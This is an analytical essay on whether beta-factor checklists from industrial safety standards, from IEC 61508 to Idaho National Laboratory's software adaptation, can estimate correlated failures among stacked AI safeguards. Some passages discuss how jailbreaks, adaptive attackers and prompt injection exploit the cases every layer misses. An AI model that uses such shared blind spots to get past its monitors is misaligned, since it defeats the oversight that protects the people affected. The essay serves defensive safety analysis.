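# Can Beta-Factor Checklists Estimate Dependence Among AI Safeguards?

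## Common-cause failure, the beta factor and layered AI safeguards

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. Engineers who design protection for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors have studied it since the 1970s because it can eliminate the benefit of a backup. Their most common measure of it is the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Where failure records are too sparse to measure β, engineers often estimate it by scoring the design on a checklist of questions and converting the total into a beta factor. Companies that deploy AI systems also rely on backup safeguards that can fail together. A similar checklist might help them estimate how often this happens, but nobody appears to have published one.

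AI developers stack safeguards because no single one is reliable enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describe this strategy as defence-in-depth, in which the next layer may still stop a harmful request that one layer lets through. The case for stacking usually rests on multiplying the layers' failure rates. Two layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases should together miss 1% of 1%, or one case in ten thousand. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly, in which case using all ten is no safer than using one.

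Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid if the second layer still misses 1% of the harmful cases that the first layer missed. If those cases are also the ones most likely to get past the second layer, the true joint miss rate (the fraction of harmful cases that every layer misses) is higher than the product, possibly much higher.

### What counts as a miss

Four kinds of safeguard make up most stacks. In refusal training, developers train the model to decline harmful requests, and a miss is a harmful request that the model fulfils. A classifier is a separate filter, often another model, that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless, and a miss is a harmful text that it labels harmless. Monitoring covers the system in operation, including its inputs, internal computations, outputs and actions, and a miss is a harmful action that goes ahead without an alarm or a block. In human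 review, a person approves or rejects what the system proposes, and a miss is a harmful item that the reviewer lets pass. These categories can overlap, since a classifier that runs on live outputs is also a kind of monitor.

An automated check may refer an action to a person instead of allowing or stopping it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on AI agents (systems that act through software tools), Yang (2026) scores such referrals both ways, as catches and as misses, because the right score depends on whether a reviewer is really there to receive them. Anyone comparing joint miss rates must first decide how to score referrals. False alarms need a separate count, because adding layers pushes the miss rate down and the false-alarm rate up. A stack misses only when every layer misses, but it raises a false alarm when any one layer does.

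### The beta factor

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, splits a shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the basic fault, which an engineer would correct to prevent a repeat. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several components to that fault. Suppose two pressure sensors take their readings through the same tap on a pipe, and solids plug the tap. The plug is the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Similarly, a company might train two AI classifiers on the same labelled examples. If those examples include no requests written in a certain cipher, both classifiers may let such requests through. The gap in the data is the root cause and the shared data is the coupling factor.

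K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part, and β is the common-cause part divided by the whole. The same number is also a conditional probability: given that a component has failed, β is the chance that the failure is a common-cause one. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the model gives

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

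The first term covers cases where a common cause defeats both layers. The second covers cases where each layer misses for its own reasons and the two misses happen to coincide. (Hardware textbooks print a slightly different version, with the terms divided by 2 and 3, since a broken valve can sit unnoticed until the next test and the formula averages over the waiting time. A safeguard that handles one case at a time has no waiting time to average over.)

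If p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, so the joint miss rate is about 0.108%, compared with 0.01% under independence. The stack lets through almost eleven times as many harmful cases as it would if the safeguards failed independently, and the common cause accounts for more than 90% of them. Even a β of 1% would roughly double the joint miss rate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, uses a similar two-barrier formula to make the same point, that a comparatively small common-cause contribution can dominate when the independent failure probabilities are small.

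The gap also widens as the layers improve. If developers cut each layer's miss rate tenfold, to 0.1%, and β stays at 10%, the joint miss rate falls only about tenfold, to about 0.01%, whereas multiplying the layers' miss rates predicts a hundredfold drop. At that point, work on whatever the layers share will usually help more than further work on the individual layers.

### Assumptions that AI layers strain

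Fleming's original beta-factor model assumes identical channels with the same constant failure rate, so it suits two valves of one make but is a poor fit for a refusal-trained model and a human reviewer. For unlike components, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that replaces the separate failure rates with their geometric mean, but they warn that the results can be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. For example, two layers with miss rates of 1% and 20% have a geometric mean of about 4.5%. If the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses, the true joint miss rate is 1%, but the formula with β = 100% gives 4.5%, which is more than the stronger layer misses by itself.

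In the beta-factor model, a common cause also disables every component at once. This introduces no error with two layers, because any shared failure disables both. With three or more, it can overstate the danger. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards) may defeat both refusal training and a classifier built on the same underlying model, but still be caught by a human reviewer. Engineers have refined the model to account for such partial failures. In the 2013 edition of the PDS method, associated with the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, a shared cause that has disabled two components disables a third only half the time, which halves the common-cause term for a triple-redundant system. However, that fraction comes from expert judgment, and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI safeguards.

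The most troublesome assumption is that failures occur at random and at a stable rate. Hardware fails when it wears out or is damaged, but a classifier that passes a given prompt today will probably pass it tomorrow, so its miss rate depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the classifier. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the safeguards, deliberately changes that mix by searching for prompts that get through and reusing them. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries at a model with prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in its input) still succeed about half the time. Yang, who measured agent checks without such an attacker, warns deployers not to treat near-independence on a fixed set of cases as protection against someone who targets the cases that all layers miss.

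Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) nevertheless apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They set β at 0.90 when the auditor and audited system share a model family, tools and hosting, 0.70 when the model version differs but some of the surroundings are the same, and 0.46 when model family, vendor and tools all differ. For several vendors' models combined with a fixed, rule-based verifier, they use 0.05. This scale is the closest thing to a checklist because it sets β according to what two systems share. But the values are modelling inputs, and only 0.46 is based on data from AI systems. Those data come from a panel of AI judges that scored generated text but did no auditing, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer indicative.

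### Layers with unequal miss rates

Researchers who measure real stacks tend to report phi (φ) instead of β. Write down a 1 for every harmful case that a layer misses and a 0 for every case it catches, and do the same for a second layer. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. With miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second is the covariance of the two columns. This identity holds for any pair of layers on any set of cases and requires no theory about causes. When two layers have the same low miss rate, φ and β nearly agree. In the example above, with p = 1% and β = 10%, φ is about 0.099.

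With unequal layers φ needs more care, because it can no longer reach 1. For p₁ smaller than p₂, Yang gives its maximum as

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For the layers that miss 1% and 20%, the maximum φ is 0.20. At that value the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one missed, even though 0.20 looks like a weak correlation. The beta factor also differs between the two layers, because all of the stronger layer's misses are shared but only 5% of the weaker layer's are. A checklist that returned a single β would have to specify which layer it applied to.

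Phi can also be negative, when one layer does best on the cases the other misses. The joint miss rate is then lower than the product of the two layers' individual miss rates. The beta factor cannot represent this because its minimum is zero.

### Shared difficulty

It is tempting to read any positive φ as the mark of a coupling factor: the same training data, say, or the same vendor. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed that components can fail together with nothing in common but the task. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote among the results. Their central quantity is an intensity function θ(x), the proportion of possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Choose two programs independently from that population,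 and the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives only the first term on the right. The second term is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Even when failure rates are low, failures are independent only under this condition, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

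The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose half of all harmful cases are easy and each of two layers misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer misses 19%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If the two layers miss independently on any particular case, both miss 0.01% of the easy cases and 3.61% of the hard ones, or 1.81% of all cases. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives only 1%.

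Eckhardt and Lee's own example was more severe. They assumed a plausible spread of difficulty, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, and calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to get below one failure in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but with varying difficulty the vote needed seventeen.

Variation in difficulty raises the joint miss rate only to the extent that the same cases are hard for each layer. If the second layer in the example missed 19% of the first layer's easy cases and 1% of its hard ones, the joint miss rate would be 0.19%, well under the product of the two layers' separate miss rates. This possibility is the best argument for combining unlike safeguards, but whether a given pair behaves this way has to be tested.

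The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently ran in 1984. Knight and Leveson's 1986 journal paper on it, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, covered 27 versions of a missile-interception program that students at two universities had written from one specification. On a million random tests, six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, while noting that the result covered a single application. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.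 A partial replication by Hatton also failed to find independence, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), though Hatton later showed that having several versions can still be worthwhile without independence.

Shared difficulty and a true common cause can produce the same data on two layers. The easy-and-hard example gives a joint miss rate of 1.81%, and so does the beta-factor formula with p = 10% and β = 10%. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when a third layer is added.

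| Layers in the stack, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate, common cause with β = 10% | Joint miss rate, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.81% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 1.07% | 0.34% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.012% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.000003% |

As layers are added, the joint miss rate keeps falling under this pattern of shared difficulty, because each layer has a fair chance of catching even the hard cases, whereas under a common cause it stops falling at βp, because some cases get past any number of layers. Ghanem and Al-Bander reach the same conclusion with a different pair of models, which are matched at two reviewers but differ at nine, where one leaves 4.64% of faults undetected and the other 0.94%. A developer cannot determine from pairwise measurements which situation holds, or therefore whether another layer of the same kind is worth adding.

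The distinction matters for a checklist even with two layers. Its questions cover coupling factors, which are design properties an assessor can look up: who built the components, what they were built from, and where they run. Difficulty is a property of the cases, so two safeguards with different vendors, training data and hosting could earn the best possible score and still miss the same hard requests.

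## The IEC 61508 checklist and how it produces a beta factor

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Annex D of Part 6 contains a checklist for estimating β. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, labels the annex informative, so engineers may use another method, for instance if they have failure data that support a more accurate figure.

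The points and worked examples below come from the first edition, IEC (2000), which has since been replaced by a second edition, IEC (2010). Rausand and Lundteigen count 37 questions in the newer checklist and 39 in the older one. The difference is in the diversity category, which went from eleven questions to nine. The score formulas and the range of possible results stayed the same.

An engineer first divides the safety system into sensors, a logic subsystem (usually a computer that decides whether to act) and final elements such as valves. Each part normally contains two or more redundant channels. Each part also gets its own β because conditions differ between them. For example, the logic subsystem may be in a controlled room while the sensors are mounted on outdoor pipework. The checklist has one set of points for sensors and final elements and another for the logic subsystem.

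### Questions and points

Each question concerns one measure against common-cause failure, and only a yes answer earns the listed points. The table gives one question from each of the eight categories, with its points for a logic subsystem in two columns, X and Y.

| Category | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 5 | 10 | Are the channels on separate circuit boards? | 3.0 | 1.0 |
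| Diversity and redundancy | 11 | 20 | Do the channels use different electrical technologies, such as electronics in one and relays in the other? | 7.0 | 0 |
| Complexity, design and maturity | 6 | 10 | Has the same hardware run in similar environments for over five years? | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Assessment and feedback | 3 | 10 | Do engineers analyse every field failure and feed the results into the design? | 0.5 | 3.5 |
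| Procedures and human interface | 8 | 10 | Do staff maintain the channels at staggered times, with tests in between? | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 | 10 | Have maintainers had documented training on common-cause failures? | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental control | 3 | 10 | Do locked cabinets or similar barriers limit access? | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Environmental testing | 1 | 20 | Has the system passed tests for heat, vibration, humidity, electromagnetic interference and other relevant stresses? | 10.0 | 10.0 |

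Some of the questions have mutually exclusive answers, such as low, medium or high diagnostic coverage. If only the best answer to each of these questions counts, the maximum score is 100 points for a logic subsystem and also for sensors or final elements.

The checklist gives some measures much more weight than others. The single question on environmental testing is worth as much as the whole diversity category and twice as much as everything about training. Procedures and training together account for 20 of the 100 points.

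Other questions overlap on purpose. Channels in separate cabinets are also on separate circuit boards, and the designer may claim the points for both. IEC strongly recommends that every category supply at least one-twentieth of the total, to stop a designer from collecting points in a few categories and neglecting the rest. A system with 80 points should have at least four from each category.

### Why the points come in two columns

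Many common-cause failures disable the channels one after another. A 1997 draft of the annex, published as IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), gives the example of a cooling fan shared by several channels. When the fan fails, every channel starts to overheat, but the channels warm at different rates and tolerate different temperatures, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first.

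That delay is useful because programmable electronics can test themselves continuously and check one another's outputs. If a test detects the first failure, the system can shut the plant down while another channel still works.

The X column holds the points for protection that diagnostic tests make more effective, and the Y column holds the rest. Using relays in one channel and electronics in the other earns points only in X, because the two technologies are likely to fail at different times under the same stress, which gives the tests longer to work. Training for maintainers earns nearly all its points in Y, because it mainly prevents mistakes. Most measures help in both ways, and the IEC split their points between the columns by judgement.

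### Credit for diagnostic tests

A third number, Z, measures how good the diagnostic tests are. It depends on the share of failures they can detect and on how often they run. For a logic subsystem the values are:

| Share of failures detected | Tests repeat within 1 minute | Every 1 to 5 minutes | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| At least 90% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At least 60% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

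If the tests run in modules, the interval is the time needed to complete the full set. Sensors and final elements are allowed longer intervals. Tests that detect at least 99% of failures earn the top value of 2.0 if they run less than two hours apart. Tests that detect at least 90% get some credit at intervals of up to a week, but those that detect between 60% and 90% get none beyond two days.

The engineer then adds up the X and Y points and calculates two scores:

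S = X + Y

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

The score S gives β for dangerous failures that the tests cannot detect, and S_D gives β_D for those they can detect. With Z = 2, every X point counts three times in S_D, so the 7 points for different electrical technologies become 21.

Detecting a fault prevents further failures only if someone or something acts on it before the next channel fails. IEC therefore allows a Z above zero only if the plant will reach a safe state before the failure can spread to every channel, and in less time than the claimed test interval. An automatic shutdown on detection meets this condition. A system may also keep running after a first fault if its tests can locate the fault and can still bring the plant to a safe state after further faults. The operator can instead have a formal procedure for investigating the cause of every fault within the test interval. Staff must then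 repair the faulty channel within that interval, or shut the plant down immediately if the fault could lead to a common-cause failure.

The rule matters for systems that vote. Suppose three channels decide by majority and tests detect a failure in one of them. If staff leave that channel in place and a second one fails, the two broken channels can outvote the one that still works.

In the process industries, which include chemical plants, IEC considers a shutdown within minutes unlikely to be feasible. If a plant cannot shut down or make repairs in time, Z must be zero for its programmable electronics, however good the tests are. S_D then equals S, so β_D equals β. An AI monitor would fail the same condition if the AI system kept running while alarms waited for a reviewer.

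### From score to beta factor

The same bands convert both scores:

| Points scored | Beta factor, logic | Beta factor, sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 up to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| 70 up to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |

IEC 61508 gives worked examples for four logic subsystems. In the two diverse subsystems, one channel is electronic and the other uses relays, and different people design, test and maintain each channel. The other two subsystems use the same technology throughout. All four receive half of the available points in the seven categories other than diversity. Each design appears once with the best diagnostic tests (Z = 2) and once with tests that earn no credit (Z = 0).

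| System | X | Y | Z | S | β | S_D | β_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, good tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 2 | 59 | 2% | 126 | 0.5% |
| Diverse, poor tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 0 | 59 | 2% | 59 | 2% |
| Same technology, good tests | 21 | 23.5 | 2 | 44.5 | 5% | 86.5 | 1% |
| Same technology, poor tests | 21 | 23.5 | 0 | 44.5 | 5% | 44.5 | 5% |

For the diverse system with good tests, S is 33.5 + 25.5 = 59, which gives a β of 2%. S_D is 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126, which gives a β_D of 0.5%. The overall rate of dangerous common-cause failures combines the two:

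common-cause rate = λ_DU × β + λ_DD × β_D

Here λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures in one channel that the tests cannot detect, and λ_DD is the rate of those they can. Suppose a channel has 1,000 dangerous failures over a long period and the tests can detect 990 of them. The formula attributes 2% of the other 10 and 0.5% of the 990 to common causes, about 5 failures in total. If the tests earned no credit, the total would be 2% of 1,000, or 20.

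Only β_D can reach the 0.5% band, which requires a score of at least 120. In the first edition, answering yes to every question for a logic subsystem, including questions that contradict one another, gives an S of only 112.5. β for undetected failures is therefore at least 1% for a logic subsystem and at least 2% for sensors and final elements. Only diagnostic tests that lead to timely action can lower the estimate further.

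The bands also produce abrupt jumps. The systems with a single technology score 44.5, half a point short of the next band. One more yes answer, even to the question worth the fewest points, would cut their β from 5% to 2%. The diverse systems score 59 and would need another 11 points before their β changed. Rausand and Lundteigen criticise the checklist because a designer who improves one or two things will often see no reduction in β.

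These examples use half marks, but IEC notes in the draft that an assessor scoring a real system is not allowed to split a question's points, so environmental testing must earn either 20 points or none. A system with a single technology would score 54.5 (β = 2%) if it passed those tests and 34.5 (β = 5%) if it had not taken them.

Some answers are also hard to give. One question is whether all components are conservatively rated, for example by a factor of two or more. Rausand and Lundteigen report that even designers can struggle with questions like this. Two competent assessors could plausibly disagree about the answer, and if the score is near a boundary, their disagreement could more than double β. Rausand and Lundteigen add that in some industries engineers avoid diversity, despite its high score, because it makes systems more complex and maintenance errors more likely.

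### Hardware only, and no calibration data

IEC limits the method to common-cause hardware failures and warns against using it to calculate an overall failure rate that includes software. The beta-factor model ties common-cause failures to the rate of random hardware failures, which cannot reflect the software's complexity. Published reports of common-cause failures also mostly concern hardware. IEC did not consider it feasible to model software failures, so it relies on the development methods in Part 3 to keep them acceptably rare. In the second edition, IEC still describes Annex D as a method for hardware-related failures.

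This is a serious obstacle for AI safeguards, because classifiers, refusal training and automated monitors are software, and human reviewers are not hardware either. The annex could at most cover the servers that run the software.

Even for hardware, IEC 61508 calls the justification for a direct link between random and common-cause failures tenuous. It keeps the link because the two tend to rise together in practice, and it suggests indirect reasons why they do. Less reliable equipment needs more maintenance, which gives staff more chances to introduce a shared fault. Complex equipment has more parts that can fail and is harder to understand, so its designers are more likely to make mistakes. Multiplying an AI safeguard's miss rate by a checklist β would require a comparable reason to expect that safeguards with more misses also have more shared misses.

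The other limitation is that the tables are based on engineering judgement, because IEC knew of no data on hardware-related common-cause failures with which to calibrate the method. This applies to the points for each question, their division between X and Y, and the bands. The worked examples therefore show how to do the arithmetic but provide no evidence that a system with 59 points has a β near 2%.

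The maximum β values also depend on the rest of the standard. IEC notes that they are lower than engineers would normally use, because it assumes that engineers have applied the standard's other techniques for preventing design and specification errors. Humphreys's 1987 checklist, on which IEC based its method, can give a β of 30%, six times the IEC maximum for logic subsystems. A developer who used the IEC values for AI safeguards without equally strict development rules would start from figures that are probably too low, even if every checklist question had a perfect counterpart for AI.

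### The Mälardalen University extension

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden, tried to update the checklist in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (2024). They added 33 questions from other published methods to the existing 37, then merged duplicates and sorted all 70 questions into ten categories.

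They thought the original list was incomplete, partly because technology and knowledge about common-cause failures had advanced. They also found too little on human factors and nothing specific to programmable controllers. The IEC list has two questions on training, one about designers and one about maintainers. The longer list has twelve on training and experience, which also cover the people who write the safety requirements, develop the application software, and install, inspect and test the system. It also adds an item on whether different channels run separately developed embedded programs.

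Govardhan Rao and colleagues had a further objection, that IEC does not explain how it chose the points. Without that explanation, nobody can work out what a new question should be worth. They therefore replaced the scoring as well. Each yes now earns one point, with partial credit only for diagnostic coverage. A category provides high support if it earns every available point, medium support if it earns at least half, and low support otherwise. High support adds 1 to a susceptibility score, medium support adds 5 and low support adds 10. With ten categories the worst total is 100, and

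β = (susceptibility score ÷ 100) × maximum β

The maximum is 10% if the company's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. This part comes from an earlier method for space launch vehicles.

In their example, a fictitious set of pressure sensors has one category with high support, seven with medium and two with low. The score is 1 + 35 + 20 = 56, which gives a β of 5.6% with a strong safety culture. Under the IEC bands, sensors with full marks for separation and half marks for everything else would score 55 and receive a β of 5%. The similarity of the two results is little evidence that either is accurate, because both rest on judgement and neither is based on a measured β.

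The new scoring makes it easy to add questions, but it has its own weaknesses. A question that does not apply counts as a yes, and such questions supply four of the fifteen points in the example's perfect score for separation. Every question in a category has the same weight, regardless of how effective the measure is. The assessor judges safety culture by impression, yet it can triple the result. With a poor culture, the same sensors would have a β of 16.8%.

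The original list may be poorly balanced as well as the wrong length. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, examined past railway safety events and found that most common-cause failures arose from operations, whereas the IEC checklist concentrates on design. Checklist weights that suit one industry may therefore be wrong for another, and AI deployment differs from both railways and chemical plants.

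Govardhan Rao also points out that a 2024 update to the standard's software part left the β method unchanged, and lists AI among the technologies that now need new defences. None of the 70 questions in the extended checklist addresses AI components.

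## Idaho National Laboratory's adaptation of a checklist to software

The IEC checklist excludes software, but researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), part of the US Department of Energy, needed beta factors for software. Nuclear plants are replacing analogue protection systems with digital ones, whose redundant channels may all run the same program, and plant risk models must include the probability that those channels fail together. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated this probability by rewriting a checklist designed for hardware.

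Idaho National Laboratory's software checklist is the closest precedent for an AI checklist, because software fails through design faults rather than wear. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a software failure as a hidden defect that particular operating conditions activate. Every copy of the program contains the defect, so every copy that meets those conditions can fail. An AI classifier may fail in a similar way when a prompt falls in a gap in its training data. However, a reactor protection program only compares a few sensor readings with fixed limits, while an AI classifier judges open-ended text.

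### Humphreys's eight sub-factors

INL started from Humphreys's 1987 checklist, which is also the basis of IEC's method. Humphreys, who developed the checklist with Rolls-Royce and Associates, asked which attributes of a system reduce common-cause failures and chose eight, called sub-factors. An assessor grades the system on each sub-factor from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries points, which count against the system, unlike IEC's. The table uses INL's recalculated points, which differ negligibly from the originals.

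| Sub-factor | What the assessor judges | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | How far the channels differ | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Separation | How well distance or barriers isolate the channels | 2,400 | 577 | 139 | 33 | 8 |
| Understanding | How well engineers know this kind of design | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Analysis | Whether designers studied shared failures | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
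| Man-machine interface | How procedures and checks govern operators and maintainers | 3,000 | 721 | 173 | 42 | 10 |
| Safety culture | Staff training and attitudes to safety | 1,500 | 360 | 87 | 21 | 5 |
| Control | Control over the physical environment | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Tests | Environmental testing | 1,200 | 288 | 69 | 17 | 4 |

Redundancy and diversity also has two intermediate grades, A+ (882 points) and B+ (212 points). The beta factor is

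β = total points ÷ 51,000

A grade of A on all eight sub-factors gives 15,300 points and a β of 0.3, while a grade of E on all eight gives 51 points and a β of 0.001. Reliability engineers weighted the sub-factors by importance, and Humphreys chose the limits on β to match values in the literature.

Each step from A, the worst grade, towards E divides the points by about four, so the worst grades dominate the total. A system with an A for separation and an E for everything else has a β of 0.048, almost three times that of a system with a C in every row.

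Shorthill and colleagues also considered a method in which the assessor gives each of 19 defences a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values together. If eighteen defences are nearly useless (0.99 each) and one is strong (0.1), β is only 0.083. They preferred Humphreys's sum because, with multiplication, one strong defence can make β low even when the other eighteen are weak.

### A wider range and new weights

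Bao and colleagues kept the sub-factors and grades but changed the points. They raised the maximum β from 0.3 to 0.999 because they expected channels without software diversity to share a large part of their software failures. They also shifted weight towards the sub-factors they considered most relevant to software.

| Sub-factor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 |
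| Separation | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 |
| Understanding | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 |
| Analysis | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 |
| Man-machine interface | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 |
| Safety culture | 6,993 | 1,244 | 221 | 39 | 7 |
| Control | 4,995 | 888 | 158 | 28 | 5 |
| Tests | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 |

The divisor is now 100,000. An A+ in either of the first two rows scores 10,112 points, and a B+ for diversity scores 1,799.

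Diversity and separation account for 48% of the worst possible score, up from 27% in the hardware table. Bao and colleagues write that they also gave human interaction more weight, but the man-machine interface's share fell from 20% to 12%, and safety culture's from 10% to 7%. An A for man-machine interface now adds 0.12 to β instead of 0.06, but only because the maximum β is higher.

Channels that all run the same program get an A for diversity, so their β cannot fall below 0.24, even with an E in every other row.

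Putting two computers in different rooms does not stop the same program from failing in both, unless the move changes the conditions in which the program runs. Shorthill and colleagues therefore renamed the checklist's separation row "input similarity". Its grade depends mainly on the number of separate input sources for each component.

### Eight processors in a reactor trip system

Bao and colleagues applied both tables to a representative reactor shutdown system based on the South Korean APR-1400 design. The system has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two bistable processors, which compare the sensor readings with a limit and signal for a shutdown when necessary. All eight processors have the same hardware and run the same program.

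| Sub-factor | Hardware grade | Software grade | Hardware points | Software points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | B+ | A | 212 | 23,976 |
| Separation | E | A+ | 8 | 10,112 |
| Understanding | A | A | 1,800 | 7,992 |
| Analysis | D | D | 25 | 45 |
| Man-machine interface | C | C | 173 | 379 |
| Safety culture | E | E | 5 | 7 |
| Control | D | D | 25 | 28 |
| Tests | C | C | 69 | 379 |
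| **Total** | | | **2,317** | **42,918** |
| **β** | | | **0.045** | **0.429** |

The software β is more than nine times the hardware β, and more than eight times the highest value the IEC bands allow for a logic subsystem. The first three rows supply 98% of the software points. Raising the other five rows to an E would reduce β only to 0.421, so under this scoring, better analysis, procedures and testing would make almost no difference.

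The A+ for separation comes from dividing four input sources by eight processors, which gives 0.5. But in Shorthill and colleagues' grading guide, exactly 0.5 falls in the range for a B, and a B would have made β 0.371. INL later moved the boundary so that 0.5 earns an A+.

### One component in several groups

A shared cause may disable only some of the eight processors. The two in each division read the same sensors, so an unusual reading might make both fail while the other divisions keep working. Bao and colleagues therefore placed each processor in two common-cause groups, one containing all eight processors and the other only the pair in its division, and graded each group separately. Because the processors in a pair don't have separate inputs, the pair's separation grade is A instead of A+, which raises the software β from 0.429 to 0.568.

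The calculation follows a modified beta-factor model that Kančev and Čepin published in 2012. If Q is the probability that one processor's software fails, then

probability that a whole group fails together = β of that group × Q

probability that the processor fails alone = (1 − sum of its groups' βs) × Q

Out of every 1,000 software failures in one processor, about 429 would disable all eight processors, 568 would disable only the pair it belongs to, and 3 would affect that processor alone. A failure assigned to a group disables all of its members, never just some of them, so the model does not count any failure twice.

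Overlapping groups would suit AI stacks, where a classifier might share a base model with the refusal-trained system and a hosting provider with a monitor. Each link could have its own β. The model also drops the assumption that every common cause disables every layer.

The βs in the example add up to 0.997. Their sum must not exceed 1, because each β is a share of the same total failure probability, and a larger sum would make the probability of failing alone negative. But the scoring allows larger sums. If the processors had earned a B instead of a C for tests in both groups, the sum would have been 1.032. Kančev and Čepin suggest remedies such as scaling the βs down until they add up to 1, but then the β for one group depends on which other groups the analyst has defined.

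Adding the βs also produces a strange result for the system's sixteen logic processors, which vote on the shutdown signals. They all run the same software on the same inputs, so their software should nearly always fail together. But they form a single group with a β of 0.568, which leaves 43% of their software failures independent. The bistable processors have less in common, since their inputs differ between divisions, yet only 0.3% of their failures are independent.

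### The November 2022 revision

Kančev and Čepin's model works only for components with the same failure probability. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, wanted to cover diverse software as well, but two different programs, like two unequal AI layers, have no single failure probability for β to multiply. They considered using the larger probability, the smaller one or the geometric mean, then chose another approach:

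common-cause probability = defence factor × probability of failure from shared defects

An analyst estimates the probability of failure from shared defects by examining the development steps the programs share and the human errors that could occur in them. The defence factor comes from the software table without its diversity row, because the shared-defect estimate already accounts for how similar the programs are. Without that row, the divisor falls to 76,000.

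The revision also sets out criteria for every grade. The extremes show how INL translated hardware questions into software ones:

| Sub-factor | Earns an A | Earns an E |
|---|---|---|
| Input similarity | All components share one source | Each component has its own source, and the inputs are fully diverse |
| Understanding | Novel, complex, off-the-shelf software with under ten years of use | Conventional, simple, purpose-built software with at least ten years of use |
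| Analysis | No analysis, no feedback to designers and no sign that they knew of the risk | Detailed analysis, formally tracked feedback and a design with diverse software |
| Man-machine interface | Nobody checks maintenance work | Alarms guarantee that maintenance is correct |
| Safety culture and training | Casual attitudes and learning on the job | Clear safety policy, regular training, specialist education and years of experience |
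| Control | Open networks and unsecured rooms | Private networks, secure rooms, single-purpose machines and close supervision |
| Tests | None | Full testing plus about a year running alongside the existing system |

INL then rescored the bistable processors. The share of failures that disable all eight fell from 43% to 14%, and the share affecting only one rose from 0.3% to 51%, although all eight still ran the same program. Removing the diversity row and changing the divisor lowered the share disabling all eight from 43% to 25%. Most of the remaining drop comes from changing the grade for understanding from A to D, because the new criteria count the design as conventional, simple and purpose-built. A threefold change within seven months, without new failure data, suggests that the original figure was very uncertain.

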